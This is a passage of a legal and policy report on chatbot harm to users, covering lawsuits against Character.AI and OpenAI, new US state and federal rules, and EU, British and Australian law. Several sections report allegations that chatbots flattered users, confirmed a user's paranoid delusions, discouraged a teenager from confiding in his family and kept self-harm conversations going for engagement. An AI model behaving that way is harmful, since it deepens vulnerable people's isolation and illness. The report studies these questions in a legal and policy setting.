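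Xue Jun points out that these conversations are private and involve only one person, so regulators can rarely see a violation. They can read a company's assessment or talk to a character themselves, but closer supervision would mean reading intimate conversations. Xue also says nobody yet knows how well the reminders and crisis measures will work. Regulators will learn from the assessments how long people use each service, but not whether its users would have been less lonely without it.

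*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) objects that the rules identify vulnerable people by a single standard, age. Minors and the elderly receive special protection, but a 35-year-old with early psychosis doesn't, even if a flattering companion is far more dangerous to him than to a healthy man of 70. The paper proposes taking users' mental state into account. This would direct help to the people who need it most, but providers would have to collect or infer highly sensitive information about every user.

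The same paper calls for a clearer definition and for separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The Interim Measures place almost all their duties on the "provider", and leave the company that runs a companion app and the developer of its model to work out how to share them.

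## Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

China's Interim Measures list a provider's duties in advance, whereas in the United States, what a company owed its users often becomes clear only after harm has occurred, when a family sues and a court has to decide. Since October 2024, bereaved families have sued Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. The cases described here have led to settlements and rulings on whether claims can go ahead, but no finding that a chatbot caused a death.

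### How a lawsuit turns harm into a duty

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and which legal duties the defendant broke. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. In deciding, the judge assumes the factual allegations are true and considers only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A family that gets past this stage can demand internal documents and question witnesses, but it hasn't proved anything yet. If the case doesn't settle, a jury normally decides the disputed facts.

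The chatbot suits mostly rely on long-established claims, whose details vary from state to state.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | How it might apply to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | A product's unsafe design caused the harm | The chatbot's flattery deepened a user's delusions |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the harm | A mother would have kept her son off the app |
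| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and caused harm by falling short of it | The company cut short its safety tests |
| Wrongful death | A wrongful act, such as negligence, caused the death | Parents seek compensation for losing their child |
| Unfair competition or deceptive practices | An unfair or misleading business practice caused a loss | A character posed as a licensed therapist |

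Under strict liability, which usually applies to design defects, a company can be liable even if it was careful. In California, a jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second test could require jurors to weigh the comfort a warm chatbot gives many lonely people against serious harm to a few.

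### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google.

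Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed in her *Order* (2025), dated 20 May. She held that Character Technologies owed a duty of care because, on the facts alleged, it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk, which the company could control. She also accepted that the app could count as a product, and declined to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She dismissed one claim, that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because their conduct wasn't directed at her.

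Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. But Garcia alleged that the founders had developed the underlying model while working at Google, that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers of such models, and that Google later supplied computing services tailored to the startup. Conway ruled that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable both as the maker of a defective component and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. The reasoning could matter to any large developer whose model or computing power runs another company's companion app, though selling ordinary cloud services on standard terms would probably not be enough to create liability.

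On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle the case before it reached a jury, as did the parties to four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) notes that the agreements still had to be finalized and approved by the courts. ABC 17 News reported that the terms weren't immediately available.

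### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. They also point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

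The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* gives more of the family's account. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it isn't a neutral source. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. The family alleges that over the following months, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and mentioned suicide six times as often as he did. That figure is hard to interpret without the transcripts, because a chatbot that keeps recommending a suicide hotline also mentions suicide often.

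In its response, filed in court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, saying the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

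San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, brought 12 California suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI supported this, while Adam's father opposed it. The order also paused the cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a judge was assigned to manage them together. On 4 August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These steps were procedural and did not test the Raines' allegations. In October, lawyers expected to add several more suits to the proceeding.

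Coordination spares the courts from deciding the same legal questions a dozen times, but the facts of the cases differ greatly. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 23-year-old allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after an upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Other plaintiffs in the group are suing over psychological harm to themselves.

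### The Soelberg cases

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker with a history of mental illness, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. Both estates allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people around him, including his mother, were conspiring against him. Hagens Berman, which represents Soelberg's estate, quotes a reply in which ChatGPT called him unusually observant and linked what he had noticed to a "divine directive".

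The two deaths led to separate lawsuits. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in California state court in December 2025. Fortune (2025) described the suit as the first wrongful death case to tie a chatbot to a homicide and the first against Microsoft. The bank accuses Microsoft of approving GPT-4o's release despite knowing that safety testing had been cut short. The suit is now one of the 12 coordinated cases. Later in December, Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court.

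OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state case covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that ChatGPT might have contributed to only one of the deaths, and that OpenAI might have known about the risk of self-harm but not of violence toward others. The state case might therefore leave questions about Soelberg's own death unanswered.

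In this ruling, Seeborg decided only that the two cases could run at the same time. He didn't rule on whether GPT-4o was defective or contributed to either death. Hagens Berman lists the ruling as a denied motion to dismiss, which is accurate but could mislead. In November 2026 the firm still listed the case as active, now before Judge William Orrick.

### Newer suits and the state attorneys general

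More private suits followed in 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in the other two say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering.

Some suits involve other kinds of harm. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT gave her advice about her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT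 Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

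These suits may be easier to win than the families' cases. A state that accuses a company of deceptive advertising generally has to prove that the company's safety claims were misleading, not that its chatbot caused a particular person's death. OpenAI's admission that safeguards can weaken in long conversations could help the states, but they would still have to show that the company had promised more reliable safeguards.

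### Did the chatbot cause the death?

A family suing over a suicide has to show that the chatbot helped cause the death. California juries ask whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it generally isn't a substantial factor if the person would have died anyway.

OpenAI's best argument is that suicide usually has many causes, some of which may long predate the chatbot. Adam Raine had reported having suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and despair may itself lead people to turn to a chatbot. The law has also traditionally been reluctant to blame one person for another's suicide. As Conway noted, Florida normally recognizes a duty to prevent suicide only when someone has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does with a patient.

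The families' best argument is that a user's existing illness doesn't excuse a company for making it worse. A company that knows some of its users are suicidal can foresee that a chatbot might deepen their isolation. The more than 100 referrals in the Raine case support both sides. They suggest that ChatGPT kept directing Adam Raine to help, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. A jury would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have done more after the tenth or fiftieth referral, such as ending the discussion of self-harm or alerting a parent.

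Population studies can help only up to a point. Suppose that using a certain chatbot multiplied the risk of suicide by R. On simple assumptions, the probability that it made the difference in a randomly chosen user's suicide would be:

(R − 1) / R

If R were 1.5, the probability would be one in three. R would have to exceed 2 to meet the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. None of the studies described earlier measured R, so the families will need evidence about the individual, such as transcripts, medical records and testimony from friends.

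The Habib case may therefore become important. According to his lawyers, Mathias had no history of mental illness, and a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life. If that is right, OpenAI can't point to an earlier diagnosis, the way it can point to Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. But teenagers often hide despair from their families, and the lack of another known cause doesn't prove that the chatbot was responsible.

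Adams's estate faces a further difficulty because another person, her son, killed her. The estate has to show that ChatGPT contributed to his decision and that OpenAI should have foreseen violence against someone who may never have used the product.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, such as cars and water heaters, and generally not to services or ideas. Courts have refused to treat the content of video games or *Dungeons & Dragons* books as a product, even when a plaintiff claimed it had inspired a killing. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. A chatbot company can also fairly argue that nobody would hold a publisher strictly liable for a sad novel that affected one reader badly.

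Garcia replied that an app can have features of both. Conway agreed and separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to block indecent content. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned its design, not any idea it conveyed.

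This distinction works well for age checks but badly for flattery. If a companion chatbot tells a lonely boy that nobody else understands him, the sentence expresses an idea, but it may also result from how the company trained the model. The plaintiffs in the coordinated cases told the San Francisco Superior Court that ChatGPT's defects include its memory, human mannerisms and flattery. A jury can hardly judge the mannerisms and flattery without reading what the chatbot wrote.

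The scientific evidence is stronger for some of these alleged defects than for others. In its defense, OpenAI could cite the month-long British trial, in which memory barely affected attachment, but that trial didn't test whether memory keeps a delusion going.

Losing this argument wouldn't necessarily end a case. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) reports that a California judge handling lawsuits against social media companies dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue. If that happened in a chatbot case, the families would have to prove that the company had been careless, which would make its internal emails and test results more important.

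### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of courts, as well as lawmakers, to penalize speech. Character Technologies argued that users have a right to receive what its characters write. Conway let the company raise this argument on its users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she wasn't prepared to hold that the characters' output was speech.

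Video games have constitutional protection because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and characters. Conway found that the defendants had compared chatbots to games without explaining how the two were alike. She also drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI. Garcia went further and argued that speech requires an intention to express something, but Conway thought this requirement applied to conduct, such as burning a flag, and not to words.

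Free speech advocates strongly criticized the order. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that Conway assumed a chatbot's words express nothing and ignored the consequences of leaving them wholly unprotected. This is the defendants' strongest argument. If a chatbot's output had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and users would lose access to those answers even though no human wrote them. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the words "at this stage" seem to leave room for the company to try again later in the case. The company lost that opportunity when the case settled.

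The families could win some claims even if a court treats chatbot output as protected speech. The court could still require a company to check ages or warn parents, since those duties don't depend on which ideas a chatbot expresses. Claims about flattery or romantic role-play are more vulnerable, because a ruling for the families would penalize particular kinds of words.

Section 230, a 1996 law, gives online platforms a separate defense by generally preventing courts from treating them as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that the judge in the California social media cases allowed claims about design as long as the plaintiffs didn't try to hold companies liable for letting harmful posts exist.

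Chatbot companies have a weaker claim to Section 230 immunity because their own models write the replies. They could argue that a model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt, or that a user designed the character. But Garcia alleged that even custom characters depend mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data. Neither Conway's order nor Seeborg's ruling settles whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's replies.

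### What the suits have changed

Companies changed their products while these cases were under way. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, and it introduced parental controls the following month. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors a year after Garcia sued. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes, but regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing the companies, so it is impossible to say how much of the change the lawsuits caused.

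Settlements spare families years of litigation and may pay them more than they would win at trial, but they set no legal precedent. The Garcia settlement produced no finding on whether the app was defective or contributed to Sewell's death, and Conway's order doesn't bind other courts because it is the ruling of one trial judge. A company can also settle the cases it is most likely to lose and fight the weaker ones, which may make the eventual precedents more favorable to it.

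A payment to one family doesn't oblige a company to protect anyone else, unless the agreement also requires changes to the product. Adams's estate has asked the court for money and for an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT.

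## Western laws and regulators on chatbots and children

A statute binds the providers it covers whether or not a family has sued them. Most US statutes on chatbots are state laws. The early ones mainly required notices and crisis protocols, while the newest also regulate what a chatbot may say to a child. The European Union, Britain and Australia rely mostly on broader laws about AI, privacy and online content.

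### California's first chatbot law

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as those that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Customer service bots and some video game characters are exempt. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, since a system can qualify even if it wasn't designed for companionship.

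Two of the law's duties protect users of all ages. A provider must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

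Minors got three further protections: a notice that they were talking to AI, a break reminder every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit content. These applied only if the provider knew the user's age, so a child who gave a false birth date could easily miss out on all three.

California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on another bill. AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, and OpenAI then jointly proposed a ballot measure but dropped it after criticism from child safety advocates and other groups. The next bill, SB 1119, built on that proposal, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

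### Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It requires providers of companion chatbots either to determine every user's age or to protect everyone as a minor.

A provider that chooses to determine ages will usually rely on a signal from the user's phone or app store, which places the user in one of four age brackets. If there is no signal, for example when someone uses a web browser, the provider needs other evidence. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed regulations would accept facial estimation, government identification or a cryptographic proof of age, but not a birth date that the user types in.

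A provider could avoid these age checks by giving every user, including adults, the children's version. By default, the chatbot wouldn't remember earlier conversations or send push notifications, and it would limit users to one hour per session and two hours a day. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the provider couldn't change these settings until it actually knew that a user was an adult. The provider would also have to take measures against simulated romance with any user, so an app that sells virtual partners could hardly choose this option. Most popular services will probably check ages instead.

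A provider that excludes minors only has to check users' ages and publish how it does so. From 1 July 2027, a provider that admits minors must assess the risks to children before launching or substantially changing a chatbot. It must also apply the same four default settings to minors, which only a parent with a linked account can change.

The provider must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behavior toward children. These include encouraging self-harm, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The chatbot also shouldn't use flattery that is "disproportionate to the context" or encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support.

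If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the provider must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It shouldn't notify the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. The final law is more careful here than the June draft, which required providers to alert linked parents by default within 12 hours of signs of substantial risk. But after a death or serious self-harm connected with the conversations, the provider must notify a parent "if practicable", with no exception in that section for a dangerous parent. The provider must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which could help families who sue.

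Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, though for emotional harm they must show serious distress.

Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Industry groups had complained about the costs, especially for startups. The exemption is understandable, but it delays outside scrutiny of the apps most likely to sell romance.

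Adam's Law also seems to leave a gap in protection for known minors. It repeals SB 243's three protections for them on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July. The rules on suicide and self-harm remain in force throughout.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051-B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state Assembly passed the bill unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups.

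The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. Unlike California's definition, it doesn't require the chatbot to be capable of a relationship, so it clearly covers ChatGPT. Customer service bots and tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else.

Providers may not offer minors a chatbot with any of twelve "unsafe" features, which fall into four groups:

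- Four concern posing as a person: suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings; claiming a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user; presenting personal opinions or emotional appeals; and deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
- Four concern drawing the user in: flattery; unprompted questions about emotions; using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago; and putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails.
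- Three concern direct dangers: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or substance abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; and sexually explicit content.
- The last covers other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general identifies them in regulations.

A provider can offer these features to adults only after checking their age. Until regulations settle the details, it can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer at least two methods of proving age, including one that doesn't require government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider. A provider that removes all twelve features for everyone seems able to avoid age checks.

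The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't expressly give families a right to sue.

Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, called New York's law the country's strongest on children's AI safety. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told ABC News (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026) that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. Read literally, the law could forbid a chatbot from playing Abraham Lincoln for a pupil's history assignment, because Lincoln was human, or from telling a pupil which of two opening paragraphs it prefers, because the answer is an opinion.

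The memory rule could even make a chatbot less safe. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that they want to die, then asks it about painkillers on Tuesday. The chatbot would need Monday's conversation to recognize the danger, and OpenAI keeps notes on earlier warning signs for such cases. New York's text appears to forbid this use of personal information, whereas California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general could clarify the rule, but an exception in the law itself would be clearer.

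### What the state laws share

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Laws in California and Hawaii and an earlier New York law were already in force. Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The table describes the laws as they stood before California and New York added new ones.

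| Subject | Common rule | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Most laws: those with human-like features that sustain relationships | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions |
| Disclosure | All 12: tell users clearly that they are talking to AI | Washington requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user; several others do so only for minors |
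| Crises | All 12: detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for repeated or severe signs |
| Minors | 10 of 12: extra protections, such as limits on sexual content | Connecticut bars offering minors a bot that is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions |
| Age | Most laws: protections for minors start once the provider is aware, or ought to be, that the user is under 18 | Providers must make reasonable efforts to estimate age in Colorado and, in some cases, in Georgia |

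Connecticut's rule is much harder to satisfy than a duty to take reasonable measures, because a provider could test its chatbot carefully and still break the rule if a harmful conversation remained foreseeable. Oregon has a more practical rule for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a helpline number. The provider must follow clinical best practices in deciding what else the chatbot should do.

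*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. A provider could build one product for the strictest state, but a legislature such as New York's would then largely decide how chatbots talk to children in other states. Differences between state laws would, however, let researchers compare their effects if providers shared the necessary data.

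### The federal inquiry and the bills in Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and limit minors' use. The FTC issued the orders under its power to gather information for studies, so they are not accusations of lawbreaking and don't require the companies to change their products. The agency can already sue companies for making deceptive claims or for collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent.

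Forty-two state attorneys general have also written to major developers, calling sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", designs that undermine people's ability to choose for themselves.

The GUARD Act, the strictest major bill in Congress, would ban minors from using AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 after narrowing its age checks from chatbots in general to companions, according to Roll Call. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. Violations could cost up to $250,000 each, and both federal and state attorneys general could sue. All chatbots would have to tell users at the start of each conversation that they are AI and don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

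The narrowing may have less effect than it appears to have. The substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) defines a companion partly as a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general-purpose assistant that comforts a teenager after a breakup might meet that definition. If ChatGPT did, OpenAI would have to keep minors out of it or stop it from having such conversations with them. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the bill's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

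The House of Representatives chose a milder approach. On 29 June 2026 it passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). One part, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require chatbots to tell minors they are AI, suggest a break after three hours and not pose as licensed professionals, as Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) described an earlier version. These duties would apply if the provider knew or should have known that the user was a minor, and the FTC and state attorneys general would enforce them.

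Key senators said the package had little chance of advancing in that form. A Senate committee has since advanced four of its own proposals on children's safety, including measures on chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Other senators have introduced rival bills. The SAFE KIDS Act would create a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

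In mid-November 2026, senators hoped to pass online safety measures as part of the annual defense bill. The measure they had already included would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, and isn't aimed at chatbots. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) also describes a new bill that would stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. That bill could matter more to families suing chatbot providers, because arbitration would keep their claims away from a judge and jury.

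### Whether federal law would override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but the child safety bills mostly avoid doing so. The KIDS Act would preserve product liability claims and state laws that give minors greater protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The GUARD Act would preserve state chatbot laws that are at least as protective.

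General AI bills are a greater threat to the state laws. A draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In June 2026, the White House offered to support federal child safety laws, including age verification, in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

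In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to draft a law overriding many state AI rules, but told them not to propose overriding child safety protections. That exception applies to the proposed law and doesn't expressly stop the task force from challenging state child safety laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

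Even a firm exception for child safety might not save every rule discussed here. Adam's Law and New York's new law would probably qualify. But SB 243's duties on suicide and disclosure also protect adults, so a court might decide that they aren't child safety rules. A 19-year-old could then lose a protection that a 17-year-old kept. Congress could prevent this by expressly preserving crisis protocols for all users.

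### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make informed decisions, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause such harm. National authorities enforce these bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

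These bans could cover a companion chatbot that persuades a lonely teenager to stop eating, but probably not the companion apps that send pleading messages when users say goodbye. In the experiments described earlier, such messages kept people chatting for about a minute longer, which a regulator would struggle to call significant harm.

A separate article requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require break reminders or a crisis protocol. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

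In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents give permission. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and consulted the public on it in 2025.

Italy used privacy law against Replika before the AI Act existed. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no effective age checks. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing personal data without a valid legal basis, giving users inadequate information and failing to verify ages. The regulator could act quickly because it only had to show that Luka had mishandled data, not that the conversations had harmed anyone. But privacy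 law can't easily stop a chatbot that flatters users but handles their data lawfully. Italy has since required parental consent for children under 14 to use AI.

New EU rules on defective products, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product and allow compensation for medically recognized psychological harm. European families who sue may therefore avoid much of the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product, but they will still have to address whether the chatbot caused the harm.

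### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines, pornography sites and services that let users share content with each other. Since July 2025, covered services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

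Parliament wrote the Act mainly with social media in mind, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies when users share characters they have created, when a chatbot searches several websites or databases, and when it can generate pornography. A private conversation with a companion without these features can fall outside the Act, even though the user may be more attached to it than to any social media account. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not ordinary flattery or emotional dependence.

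Australia addresses companion chatbots more directly through industry codes, which companies draft and the eSafety Commissioner can register and enforce. Codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 cover companion chatbots that could give children sexual content or material promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Providers must assess the risk and keep such material from minors, using age checks where necessary. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. In October 2025 the commissioner ordered four companion chatbot providers, including Character Technologies and Chai Research, to explain how they protect children.

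The British and Australian rules mainly concern harmful material. They would apply more readily to a chatbot character that describes methods of self-harm than to one that gradually persuades a child to stop seeing friends. American states have gone further in regulating the relationship between chatbot and user, so their laws face more serious constitutional objections.

### Free speech objections

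The First Amendment protects companies' right to speak and users' right to receive speech, and minors have such rights too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. If chatbot replies count as speech, a legislature can't restrict them merely because it considers them bad for children.

Courts apply stricter tests to some kinds of rules than to others. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass, a state must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The table applies the Congressional Research Service's account of these tests to chatbots, though that account concerned the KIDS Act, not the state laws.

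| Kind of rule | Example | Test a court might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Factual notice about a product | Telling users that they are talking to AI | A lenient test, if the notice is uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome |
| Design limit that doesn't depend on content | Turning off push notifications | Intermediate scrutiny, or less if the rule doesn't restrict speech |
| Age check for material that is obscene for minors | Sexual role-play | Intermediate scrutiny |
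| Limit on a minor's access to other speech | Banning minors from AI companions | Possibly strict scrutiny |
| Limit on particular messages | Banning flattery or personal opinions | Probably strict scrutiny |

In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, applying intermediate scrutiny. That decision helps states defend age checks for sexual role-play but offers less support for checking an adult's age before a chatbot may express an opinion. New York's law therefore looks more vulnerable than SB 243, which mainly requires notices and crisis referrals.

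New York could reply that flattery is a design defect, as a family suing a chatbot company might. It could also argue that an AI has no opinions. Both arguments have some merit, but the law would still stop a 17-year-old from receiving a chatbot's view on a poem or an election. A rule against deceptive claims of human feeling would be easier to defend than a ban on opinions, because it concerns misleading statements about the product.

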